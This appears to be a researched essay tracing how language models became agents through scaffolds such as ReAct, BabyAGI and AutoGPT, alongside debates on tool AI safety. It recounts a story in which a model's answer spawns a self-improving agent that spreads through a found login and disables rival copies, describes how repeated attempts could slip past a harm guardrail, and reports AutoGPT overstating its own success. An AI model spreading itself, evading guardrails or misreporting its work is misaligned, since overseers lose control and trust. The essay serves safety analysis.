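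Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while not being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only after being trained with rewards on complex tasks. He also imagined an AI that could run experiments for hours or days and interpret the data very well, but would forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because nobody had trained it to keep track for that long.

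Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was not agentic but drew a different lesson. He described it as a large collection of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that it lacked agency because it lacked the deeper problem-solving patterns that real scientific work needs. He argued that a system that learns to do science will also be able to pursue goals, just as one that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that, because the two tasks have so much in common. Designing an experiment already involves planning, since one has to search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between two hypotheses.

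GPT-3 fits both explanations, since it was neither very agentic nor very good at science. Telling them apart would require a much stronger model trained on prediction alone. If that model did original science and still showed no sign of agency, Ngo would be right. Developers never ran this test cleanly, because they began training their models on tasks as well. Yudkowsky also doubted that the dangerous system would look like GPT-3, because GPT-3 had no setting that would make it search more deeply, as a game-playing program does. Later "reasoning" models have something like that setting, because they can write out more or fewer steps before they answer.

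The two men came closest to Karnofsky's proposal when Ngo described a planner that only plans for hypothetical situations. Someone gives it a situation, real or not, and a goal, and it writes a plan that would lead from one to the other. Ngo thought this differed from a system trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but pointed out that anybody could describe the real world to it and call that the hypothetical. The moderator, Nate Soares, observed that it would still only describe plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" (a shell command is an instruction typed to a computer's operating system).

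This is Karnofsky's point about separable steps in reverse. If a programmer can easily replace "carry out A" with "display A", another programmer can easily change it back. A system that only displays A is still safer than one that carries it out, but its safety depends on who can make that change. Anyone who can call a language model from a program can write the extra line, and in the spring of 2023 the makers of AutoGPT and BabyAGI did more or less that.

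One commentator on the exchange imagined asking a perfect text predictor to continue a document that lists what a malevolent superintelligence did next. The commentator argued that the predictor would have to work out exactly what such an agent would do, so it would contain a complete model of the agent, lacking only a connection to the world. This follows for a perfect predictor of what a real superintelligence would write. A network trained on human text has instead learned how people write about malevolent machines, mostly in science fiction. The gap between the two predictors may narrow as models improve, but a lower prediction loss on human text doesn't by itself close it.

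### Who checks the plan?

Yudkowsky also gave a reply that doesn't depend on the extra line of code. He said that if an AI designs a microscopic machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person copies it from the screen into an email. The person makes this safer only if they can tell a good sequence from a lethal one.

Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be as free of aims as the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a set of steps selected for their consequences, however the system produces it. He added that a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" also safely outputs a high-level plan, but people can think of that plan without help. The plans worth having are the ones people couldn't find for themselves, and he expected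 those to be hard to check.

Yudkowsky allowed an exception for formal proofs, which a simple program can verify line by line. If proving a theorem could save the world, he would have wanted researchers to work on that at once. The same reasoning extends to many other useful answers that are hard to find but fairly easy to check, such as the fault in a long program or the two factors of a large number. Yudkowsky set these aside because he was looking for an act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he could think of none whose plan people could check so easily. Someone who doesn't require such an act can accept his argument about unverifiable plans and still think that a tool which answers checkable questions is useful and reasonably safe.

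In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern also notes that as a tool succeeds and people come to trust it, they examine its answers less before acting on them. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may omit the one drawback its users would care about. Karnofsky's tool has to produce such a summary, and somebody has to decide what makes a summary good. If the builders train it on users' approval, they will get summaries that users approve of. These may be accurate, or they may make every plan sound attractive, and if users can't tell which, training on their approval won't favor the accurate ones.

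Kenton and other researchers had made a similar point in 2021. They argued that a language model that can only output text can still deceive or manipulate its readers, and that this can happen by accident because its designers misspecified what they were training it to do. Neither their argument nor Armstrong's depends on the model planning to cause harm.

Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless program, changes the traffic it describes. Gwern points out that countless drivers follow its directions, and that the routes that are best for each driver can make traffic worse for all of them. Drivers don't have to obey, but in practice most do, so the effect on a side street is much the same as if the program were steering the cars. The harm in this case is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, but it shows that a program can shape the combined result even when each person makes their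 own decision.

### "A tool, not a creature"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the argument to the United States Senate on 16 May 2023, when he testified about regulating AI. According to GeekWire, he told the senators that it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that people have a great deal of control over how they use it. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) introduces ChatGPT as one of the company's "AI tools". At a dinner with House members, according to CNN (2023), he drew the same contrast and said that AI could help with "tasks, not jobs". Representative Ro Khanna, who attended, thought Altman helped most by "ramping down the hype".

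Altman's contrast differs slightly from Karnofsky's. Altman compared tools with creatures, which are alive and have needs, and by that comparison almost any program is a tool, including an autopilot. Karnofsky asked whether a program shows its result to a person or acts on it. GPT-4 could be a tool in Altman's sense and still choose the actions in an agent loop, as it already did for people experimenting with AutoGPT that spring. Altman's point about control was stronger, but he qualified it himself. GeekWire reports his concern that as AI became more accurate, users might stop being sceptical and stop checking.

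Twenty months later, in January 2025, Altman predicted on his blog that the year might see the first AI agents "join the workforce" (Fortune, 2025). Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, also quotes Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who said that ChatGPT would go from being "this super smart thing" to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport thought a year later that the forecast had failed.

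Altman's statements are consistent, because in 2023 he was describing GPT-4 and in 2025 he was describing future products. But the user's role had shrunk. In 2023 he reassured the Senate by saying that people control how they use the tool. By 2025 OpenAI was offering to take some of the steps that had given users that control. It presented this as an improvement, which it probably is for people with a lot of paperwork.

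### Why owners of tools want agents

Gwern had argued that this would happen to any successful tool. The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a person's share of the working time is h, and the AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system, so better software can at most double the system's speed. Human review also takes up a larger share of the delay as the software improves. If a job takes ten minutes and review takes five of them, review accounts for half the delay. Once the software needs only thirty seconds for its part, review accounts for 91%.

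There are other pressures besides speed. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the people mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and this still won games. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human player, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A supervisor who can no longer tell a good move from a bad one adds errors as well as delay. People also generally want the result rather than the advice, as when they use a map program to get somewhere.

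Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in some fields, but says the pressure will remain. Chess is a favourable case for the argument because the result of a game shows within hours who was right. Owners may have good reason to keep paying for a slow reviewer in fields like medicine, where errors take years to appear.

This argument doesn't show that tools are dangerous, but it gives a reason to expect that people will let them act instead of only asking them for answers. That undermines the premise that people decide what to do with the answers. Karnofsky had treated the person who launches an agent as a reckless exception whom security measures might stop. If Gwern is right about the incentives, ordinary customers will launch agents too, and a policy of building only tools will have to restrain almost everybody.

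The other half of Gwern's essay holds that agents will also be more intelligent. Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything a tool can do, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V the value of a strategy, then

max over A of V ≥ max over T of V

The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. This is mathematically correct, but it compares the best strategies in each set, and training may not find them. The agent's set is larger and so harder to search, and Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The argument also allows the best tool to be as good as the best agent at some tasks, as it might be at proving theorems.

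The essay therefore relies on examples in which choosing helps a system to learn. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients. A network recognises images better when it chooses which parts to concentrate on. A program that picks its own training examples can learn from fewer of them. These gains are real, but some of the examples involve "action" only in a very weak sense. GPT-3 also has attention mechanisms, which give some earlier tokens more influence than others over the next prediction, and nobody would call it an agent for that reason. The examples support the claim that intelligent systems benefit from controlling their own computation, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems benefit from having aims in the outside world, which is what people were afraid of.

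Gwern's evidence is better for intermediate cases, such as a model that can look things up, run code and check whether it worked. Such a model has more ways to reach a correct answer than one that relies on memory. A company that wants only good answers therefore has a reason to give its model tools, and someone can then use those same tools to have the model carry out tasks.

### The request for paperclips

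A short story that appeared on an AI safety forum in 2022 goes further. It tries to show how a model with no aims at all could produce a disastrous agent merely by answering well. It goes roughly like this:

1. A developer has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. It has no lasting goals, its owner has tested it carefully, and it has been behaving well.
2. The owner needs a lot of paperclips and asks how to get them. The model suggests buying them online, which is sensible.
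3. The owner asks for more creative ideas. The model replies with a short program, which asks a language model for ways of getting paperclips, asks it again for code that would carry out each idea, and runs the code.
4. The owner reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it.
5. The story then supposes that the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. But one of the many calls to the model might also have noticed that the whole effort was badly coordinated, and written a better version of the program to coordinate it.
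6. That version calls the model for further improvements. It spreads to other computers through a login it finds in a file, stores its results in a database and shuts down the competing copies. What began as an answer is now a large, self-improving system devoted to paperclips.

Each call to the model just produces a very good answer to the question it is given, without any goal of making paperclips or becoming an agent. But an agent is a very good way to get a lot of something, so a very good answer can be to create one. The author concluded that the answers are dangerous because they are good enough to bring powerful and dangerous methods within reach. Preventing the model from calling itself wouldn't help much, because its answer could suggest calling a different model.

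The story assumes that somebody runs the code on a machine with internet access and plenty of computing power, and that thousands of short calls build on one another faster than their errors accumulate. The author says that the program might fail because of accumulating errors, and that the outcome depends on the model being extraordinarily capable. Even granting all that, I would most question the story's assumption about what a good answer is.

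In text written by people, a request for paperclips is usually followed by advice about shops, so a predictor that tried to maximize the number of paperclips would predict badly. The author answers that skill at prediction brings a small amount of general skill at finding what works. That may be true, but the story also needs this skill to be aimed at making paperclips without limit, and neither minimizing the prediction loss nor meeting an ordinary customer's request requires that.

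A critical commenter objected to the theory behind the story, which seemed to treat agency as independent of optimisation power (the power to find options that score very highly). The commenter called this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, and said the separation looks plausible only because the discussion is so abstract. The objection has some merit, because if optimisation power means reliably bringing about an unlikely outcome despite obstacles, it is almost the same as agency in the behavioural sense. A defence of the story in another thread used a different meaning, on which a thing can be close to the best possible without doing any optimising. The line that best fits the points on a chart is an example, and it plainly isn't an agent.

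With that meaning the separation makes sense, but it proves less, because a trend on a chart doesn't take actions such as recruiting other computers. Only a modest part of the story survives the objection, which is that a system that is not an agent can write a program that turns the same system into an agent when somebody runs it. This doesn't require superhuman ability, since human programmers wrote the loop for AutoGPT. The runaway improvement in the last step is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

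### Non-agency as an engineering problem

Karnofsky expected programmers to build tools by default. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has since 2025 promoted a version of the idea in which engineers have to make a model non-agentic and then keep it that way. He doesn't regard today's chatbots as safe tools, because training a model to imitate people and to please them may teach it to pursue goals as people do.

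His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead. One component generates theories that could account for the data, another uses them to answer questions, and both represent their uncertainty explicitly. If someone asks whether a drug will damage the liver, the system should give a probability that reflects all the theories still compatible with the evidence, rather than the reply that a doctor would write or a user would like. This restores some of what Karnofsky wanted and language models lack, because people are supposed to be able to inspect the theories and their probabilities.

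Bengio also proposes using the system as a guardrail for AIs that are agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate is above a fixed limit. This partly answers Gwern, because it doesn't require everybody to give up agents, and a machine can check each action much faster than a human reviewer can.

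Yudkowsky's remark about the extra line of code applies here. A system that can estimate how likely an action is to cause harm can presumably also estimate how likely the action is to make money. Someone could write a program that lists a thousand actions, queries the system for how likely each is to make money, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. That program would be an agent in Karnofsky's sense. The system's builders therefore have to control who can query it and how its answers are used, as well as how they train it.

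The guardrail also has to withstand repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 1,000 different harmful proposals then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000). An agent that learns from each refusal could do better, so the guardrail would need to count the attempts and shut the agent down long before the thousandth.

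## How a program around the model makes it act

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a planner needed only a one-line shell command to act in the world. Over the next two years, people wrote slightly longer programs that put an unchanged language model in an agent loop.

### The loop, line by line

In outline, the program is:

```
prompt = goal + list of tools + worked examples
repeat at most N times:
    text   = model(prompt)        # a thought and a requested action
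    action = read_action(text)
    if action is "finish": return the answer and stop
    result = execute(action)
    prompt = prompt + text + result
```

Only one of these lines calls the model. The goal is a sentence at the top of the prompt, so every call includes it. The limit N ends the run if the model never outputs a request to finish.

The program also has to interrupt the model. If nothing stops the model after it writes a request for a web search, it will go on to write plausible but invented results, because results come next in texts of this kind. So the program stops the model after the request and inserts the real results there. When a chat model without tools writes "Your flight is booked", it is inventing a result in the same way, because no program has supplied a real one.

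Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used a quiz question that shows the loop recovering from a small setback. The question is which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*. The program offers three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" finds the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" gives an answer. With the thoughts paraphrased, the run goes like this:

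1. The prompt contains the question. The model writes that it should look up the first title, and requests a search for "Adam Clayton Powell". No page has exactly that name, so the program adds an error message and a list of similar titles, one of which ends in "(film)".
2. The prompt now contains the question, the failed search and the list. The model requests a search for the title marked as a film. The program adds the opening of that page, which describes a 1989 documentary about an African-American politician.
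3. The model writes that this film is not about Finnish rock groups, so the answer must be the other one. It then requests "finish" with *The Saimaa Gesture*, and the program stops.

The second request depends on the error message from the first, so no one could have written it into the program in advance. The run also ends without a search for *The Saimaa Gesture*. The answer is right, but only because one of the two films in the question had to fit.

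People wrote this run by hand. It was one of six solved examples that Yao and colleagues put at the top of the prompt so that a text predictor would continue a new question in the same format.

### ReAct

Language models were already choosing actions in systems built before ReAct (short for "reason" and "act"). WebGPT (2021) used a language model trained on human feedback to operate a web browser and answer questions. In SayCan (2022), a language model proposed actions for a robot, and a second model ranked them by how feasible they were in the robot's surroundings. Inner Monologue (2022) added feedback from the surroundings to the text the language model was given, which Yao and colleagues believed made it the first closed loop of this kind. Some of the essays that said language models were not agents were written after these systems.

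What ReAct added was free-form reasoning between the actions. In the usual notation, an agent at step t has seen a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

of observations o and actions a, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An action from L is called a thought. It changes nothing in the world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, to c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and so changes the probabilities of the actions that follow. A thought such as "the lamp is probably on a desk" makes a request to go to a desk more likely. The notation has lasted, too: *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which concerns industrial 3D printing, still sets out the loop in these terms.

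Yao and colleagues tested the method mainly with PaLM-540B, a Google base model, and kept its weights fixed. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player gets a task, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and types commands like "go to coffeetable 1". A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. For each of the six task types, the researchers wrote out three solved games. Each prompt included two of these, and varying the choice and order gave six prompts per task type.

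On 134 new games, the best version succeeded 71% of the time, the average was 57% and the worst was 48%. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, the best version succeeded 45% of the time. BUTLER, a smaller system trained to imitate about 100,000 expert games for each type of task, reached 37% in the best of its eight runs.

The other action test was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. An instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and a purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement. With one example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. A system trained on human purchases succeeded on 29.1%, and one also trained on rewards succeeded on 28.7%. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

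On quiz questions that require combining two or more Wikipedia pages, the loop alone did not improve accuracy. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly less than the 29.4% PaLM scored by reasoning from memory without searching. In a sample of 50 failures from each method, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action over and over, were more common with ReAct and caused 47% of its failures. Searches that found nothing useful caused another 23%.

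In one ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one of its written thoughts and added some hints to another. The system then completed the task. The edits didn't change the model's weights, so whatever plan the system was following must have been at least partly in the text.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that ReAct's gains in tasks like ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the solved examples and the new task, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could spoil the results. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison by Yao and colleagues, in which removing only the thoughts lowered the score. But their prompt did contain two solved games of the same type as the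 game to be played, so ReAct's 71% success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform on a task for which nobody has written out a solution.

### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

AutoGPT and BabyAGI took the loop to a much wider public in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards made AutoGPT. He was a game developer in Scotland with his own studio, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, made BabyAGI. Early commentary sometimes confused the two programs and credited AutoGPT to a venture capitalist.

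Nakajima was a partner at a small investment firm in Seattle. Fortune (2023) reported that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. He shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March. A friend suggested the program's name, and Nakajima wrote in the project's notes that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI (artificial general intelligence). The version he released had 140 lines, 105 of them code.

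BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks outside the model. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the program then repeats these steps, which Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe as a cycle of execution, creation and prioritisation:

1. Take the first task off the list, look up related earlier results, and have the model carry out the task.
2. Store the result in the external memory.
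3. Give the model the objective and the result, and ask it for any new tasks that follow.
4. Ask the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

The memory is a vector database. The program converts each result into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each new task the same way and retrieves the stored results whose numbers are closest. The prompt can stay short however long the program runs, because it includes only the results that seem relevant.

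The loop ends when the task list is empty, but nothing in the design makes the list shrink. If each cycle completes one task and adds m new ones, a list that starts with one task contains 1 + n(m − 1) tasks after n cycles. With m = 3, that is 41 tasks after 20 cycles. For the loop to end, the model has to stop suggesting tasks or the user has to limit the number of cycles.

BabyAGI could also plan without acting. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a version built with a popular programming toolkit, includes an example without any tools. In that example, the program draws up a list of tasks but produces no concrete results when it executes them. If a user asked it to research flights, it would list "compare the fares" as a task but produce only a paragraph of text.

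The current project notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, credit the original BabyAGI with introducing task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents. That overstates its role, since SayCan had already used a language model to plan robot tasks in 2022. BabyAGI's contribution was to show how little code this took. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, the paper that announced BabyAGI, was written by GPT-4 from the code, according to a note on the Lifeboat Foundation's copy. The paper mentions a "security/safety agent" among possible future improvements.

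AutoGPT leaves more of the organising to the model. The user gives only general goals at the start. At each step the model writes out its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work, and then a command for the program to run (Yang, Yue and He, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, 2023). The survey *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) lists internet searches, short- and long-term memory, plug-ins and repeated checks of progress toward the goal among AutoGPT's features. The model judges that progress, so if it wrongly writes that the goal has been reached, the program has no other way to detect the mistake.

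### What the first programs accomplished

Programs such as AutoGPT accomplished very little. AutoGPT became the most popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within weeks of its release, but users reported that it strayed off topic, got stuck repeating a step and left work half finished. Some found it useful for market research, but people could already get most of what it did well from GPT-4 or Bing by typing a few more prompts themselves.

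Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT on ReAct's two action tests with four models. Each model had the same scaffold, which described each tool and gave one to three examples of its use, but no complete solved game. On the 134 ALFWorld games, GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5%, Anthropic's Claude in 8.2%, GPT-3.5 in 7.5% and Vicuna, a small open model, in none. On the first 50 WebShop instructions, the success rates were 24%, 14%, 12% and zero, in the same order. Vicuna failed because it couldn't write its requests in the format the program required.

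WebShop tested so few instructions that Claude and GPT-3.5 differ by a single purchase. But the gap between GPT-4 and the other models on ALFWorld is far too large to be chance. Since every model used the same scaffold, most of the competence must have come from the model. The tests also included a simple program that always bought the first search result. It could act without a model, but it succeeded only 6% of the time.

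The results also bear on the dispute about ReAct. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-3 with solved games in its prompt completed 78% of the same 134 games. GPT-3.5, a later model from the same company, completed 7.5% in AutoGPT without solved games in its prompt. Yang and colleagues suspected that the missing examples explained the low scores, though the two scaffolds differ in other ways that may account for part of the gap. They noticed that GPT-3.5 and Claude had trouble working out how to heat a mug when told only to heat it. GPT-4 needed less help, which suggests that better models could do without some of what people had been writing into the prompt.

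Weaker models were also poor at detecting their own failures. With Claude, AutoGPT reported completing 79% of the ALFWorld games, but it had done the task in only about a tenth of those. With GPT-4, it reported completing fewer games, 58%, but about 63% of those were successes.

The loop also made the system easy to influence with suggestions. When Yang and colleagues added a suggestion from a small model trained on WebShop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to 30%, and five suggestions raised it to 32%. Random suggestions lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 12% to 6%. *AutoGen* (2023) reports that AutoGPT, when tried on a different set of browser tasks, had difficulty following the instructions for using the test at all.

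Within weeks, someone had set up ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to cause mayhem and destroy humanity. It made no more progress than other copies made toward running a profitable company, so it is poor evidence of what such systems could do, but it is good evidence of what people would ask them to do. One participant in AutoGPT's online chat, where people streamed their experiments, said that the most common trial task was making paperclips. Most of these users were joking, but the program handled joke goals the same way as serious ones. Karnofsky had expected only someone reckless to launch a dangerous agent, and in 2023 anyone with access to GPT-4 could give an agent a dangerous goal for fun.

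### Twenty-five characters in a small town

AutoGPT and BabyAGI looked up old results but had no good way to decide which mattered. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) designed a more careful memory and tested it on 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT, then produced everything the characters did and said over two days of game time.

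Without a plan, the model was bad at choosing what a person should do next. When given a description of a student named Klaus and asked what he would do at noon, it answered that he would eat lunch. It gave the same answer for 12:30 and 1 p.m. Each answer was a likely continuation for that time of day, but eating lunch three times in a row was absurd. Building an agent from a predictor is difficult in general for the same reason, because a series of plausible next steps need not add up to a plausible course of action.

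Park and colleagues had the model plan the day so that Klaus, a simulated character, would not eat lunch repeatedly. The model wrote a plan in five to eight parts, then broke each part into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The program stored the plan and included it in later prompts. With the plan, Klaus ate lunch once and went to the library.

The program also recorded everything that each character noticed, which soon came to more than the context window could hold. To choose what to include, it gave every memory a score:

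score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term is scaled to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of the memory, from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. Suppose a student is talking about a chemistry test. The memory of this morning's breakfast might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and that of a conversation with the chemistry teacher last week 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the older memory goes into the prompt first.

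The program also had the model draw general conclusions from the records, a step called reflection. Two or three times a day, it gave the model a character's 100 most recent memories and asked what questions could be answered from them. It then retrieved memories related to each question and had the model write conclusions that cited the supporting memories. Without reflection, when the model had to choose someone for Klaus to spend an hour with, it picked Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often but barely knew. With reflection, it picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

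To test persistence, the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café. Over two days she invited guests and decorated the café with a friend's help. Twelve other characters heard about the party, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said when asked that they were interested but had never put the party in their plans. If the researchers set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made breakfast again, which is the kind of response to an obstacle that the behavioural sense of "agent" requires.

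The memory failed in odd ways. Another character, Tom, remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was not sure there was a party. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, even for a Shakespeare reading or a networking event that had nothing to do with her interests, and she eventually said she was very interested in English literature. Her aims existed as text, so other characters' text could gradually change them.

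In a separate test, 100 people ranked interview answers by how believable they were. Answers from the full design ranked highest, ahead of those from versions without reflection, without reflection or planning, and without any memory, in that order. They also beat answers that hired workers had written in character. But believability is a weaker standard than success, because a character who forgets a party can still be believable. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars in model use. Park and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the characters' behaviours "do not imply genuine agency", and compared the characters to those in Disney animation.

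### The missing parts

Most of the properties that sceptics had found lacking in language models now had a counterpart somewhere in the scaffold.

| Said to be missing | What supplied it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | A sentence from the user, repeated in the prompt at every call | An aim that would remain if someone deleted the sentence |
| Memory | The growing prompt, and a store of earlier results that the program searches | Lasting learning, since the weights stayed fixed, and reliable retrieval |
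| Action | Tools that the program runs when the model's output requests them | Good judgement about which action to take |
| Feedback | Results and error messages added to the prompt | Reliable recognition of failure, and of success |
| Persistence | The instruction to repeat, with a task list or a plan | The ability to stay on course, and to stop at the right time |

Most entries in the last column describe something the systems did badly, which better models or scaffolds might improve. The entry about an aim that persists after the sentence stating it is deleted is different, because the designers never tried to give the systems such an aim. A system that drops the goal when told to is better anyway for someone who wants a flight to Lisbon.

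### What the loop refuted

ReAct is the clearest counterexample to some people's inference that a model that predicts text cannot be part of a system that pursues goals. It used PaLM, a base model, without changing its weights, so the model was as much a pure predictor as GPT-3 was in 2020. Run in a loop, PaLM found lamps and bought nightstands, and it adjusted its search when an object was not where it had looked first. Chalmers had already allowed in 2020 that a predictor could be part of such a system.

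Pursuing the goal took both the model and the scaffold. Without a scaffold, GPT-4 could have described how to heat a mug but could not have heated one. One could object that the scaffold did the pursuing and the model only filled in the blanks, but the scaffold is the same program for every task and contains no information about where people keep lamps. When Vicuna filled in the blanks, AutoGPT completed no tasks.

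The results of 2023 did not settle how competent such systems could become, and only later measurements could. Errors might always make them fail at long tasks, or each new model might improve on the last by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

The loop also did little to weaken the argument that the network has no goals of its own. If anything, it supported the premise that one network will serve opposite aims, since turning AutoGPT into ChaosGPT took only a different goal in the prompt. Someone who had said in 2022 that GPT had no goals of its own could still say so after seeing AutoGPT, but could no longer infer from it that nothing built on GPT would pursue a goal. The argument that language models were safe had depended on that inference.

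Yao and colleagues had also tried changing the weights. They took 3,000 runs in which ReAct had answered a quiz question correctly and trained smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce the thoughts and actions. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights did better on such questions than a model with 62 billion did with any of the prompts they tried. The searching and checking behavior was now partly stored in the weights, so it no longer depended entirely on examples in the prompt.

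## The argument that language models cannot plan or finish long tasks

ReAct and AutoGPT showed that a language model could be part of a system that pursues a goal, but these early systems failed at most of the tasks people gave them. Some critics thought later systems would fail too. Yann LeCun argued that errors accumulate in anything written one token at a time. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that language models recall plans instead of constructing them. Sarah Constantin argued that the models don't understand causes and can't keep the same goal when the description of the world changes. If any of these limits is permanent, systems built on language models should keep failing at long tasks. Since 2023, several groups have measured whether they do.

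### Errors that multiply

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he presented his argument at a debate at New York University in March 2023. One of his slides called models that write token by token "doomed". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model writes its answer one token at a time and cannot take a token back.
2. Each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
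3. Text that has left this set does not return to it.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.
5. Only a major redesign could fix this.

People soon applied the same formula to an agent's steps. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a task of 500 steps succeeds 0.7% of the time.

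Suppose the system detects every error and retries the step once, with the same chance of success as before. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.9999^100, or about 99%, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

The first calculation assumes that the task needs every step, that all steps are equally risky, that errors are independent and that any error is fatal. The second drops the last assumption, but it assumes that the system can recognise and undo its errors, and that a retry won't repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Some errors can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. If the system notices only half its errors, the 99% falls to 60%. If it notices all of them but half the retries fail, the figure is 61%. The result therefore depends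 heavily on whether a system can tell that it has made a mistake, and AutoGPT was bad at this.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of LeCun's argument, because a model can write that its last step was wrong and start again. The mistake stays in the text, but the answer can still be correct. The argument also needs a value for e, which premise 2 doesn't give. If every error is fatal, e must be about 0.07% for half of all 1,000-token answers to be correct. The formula doesn't rule out training that pushes e below that, even to a tenth of it, so step 5 needs separate evidence.

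### Blocks in disguise

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had worked on automated planning for decades, made a claim that was easier to test. Renaming the actions shouldn't affect a program that plans, because it works from rules about what each action requires and changes, but a program that has memorised plans from its training text should then do badly.

With Karthik Valmeekam and others he built PlanBench, a set of planning problems released in 2022. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, an old exercise in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a description. The hand can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it, so to get a red block from under a blue one, the hand has to move the blue one first. An ordinary program called a validator checks each plan by going through its steps.

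In the disguised variant, Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers kept every rule but changed the names. Picking up a block became "attack", putting one on another became "overcome", and a block that rested on another "craved" it. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved about 1% of 600 ordinary problems and GPT-4 solved about 34%. GPT-4 solved about 4% of the disguised problems.

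This was strong evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it had memorised its plans, because the new names were misleading as well as unfamiliar. "Attack" has associations that interfere with a rule about lifting blocks. People also reason worse about abstract rules than about everyday ones with the same logic.

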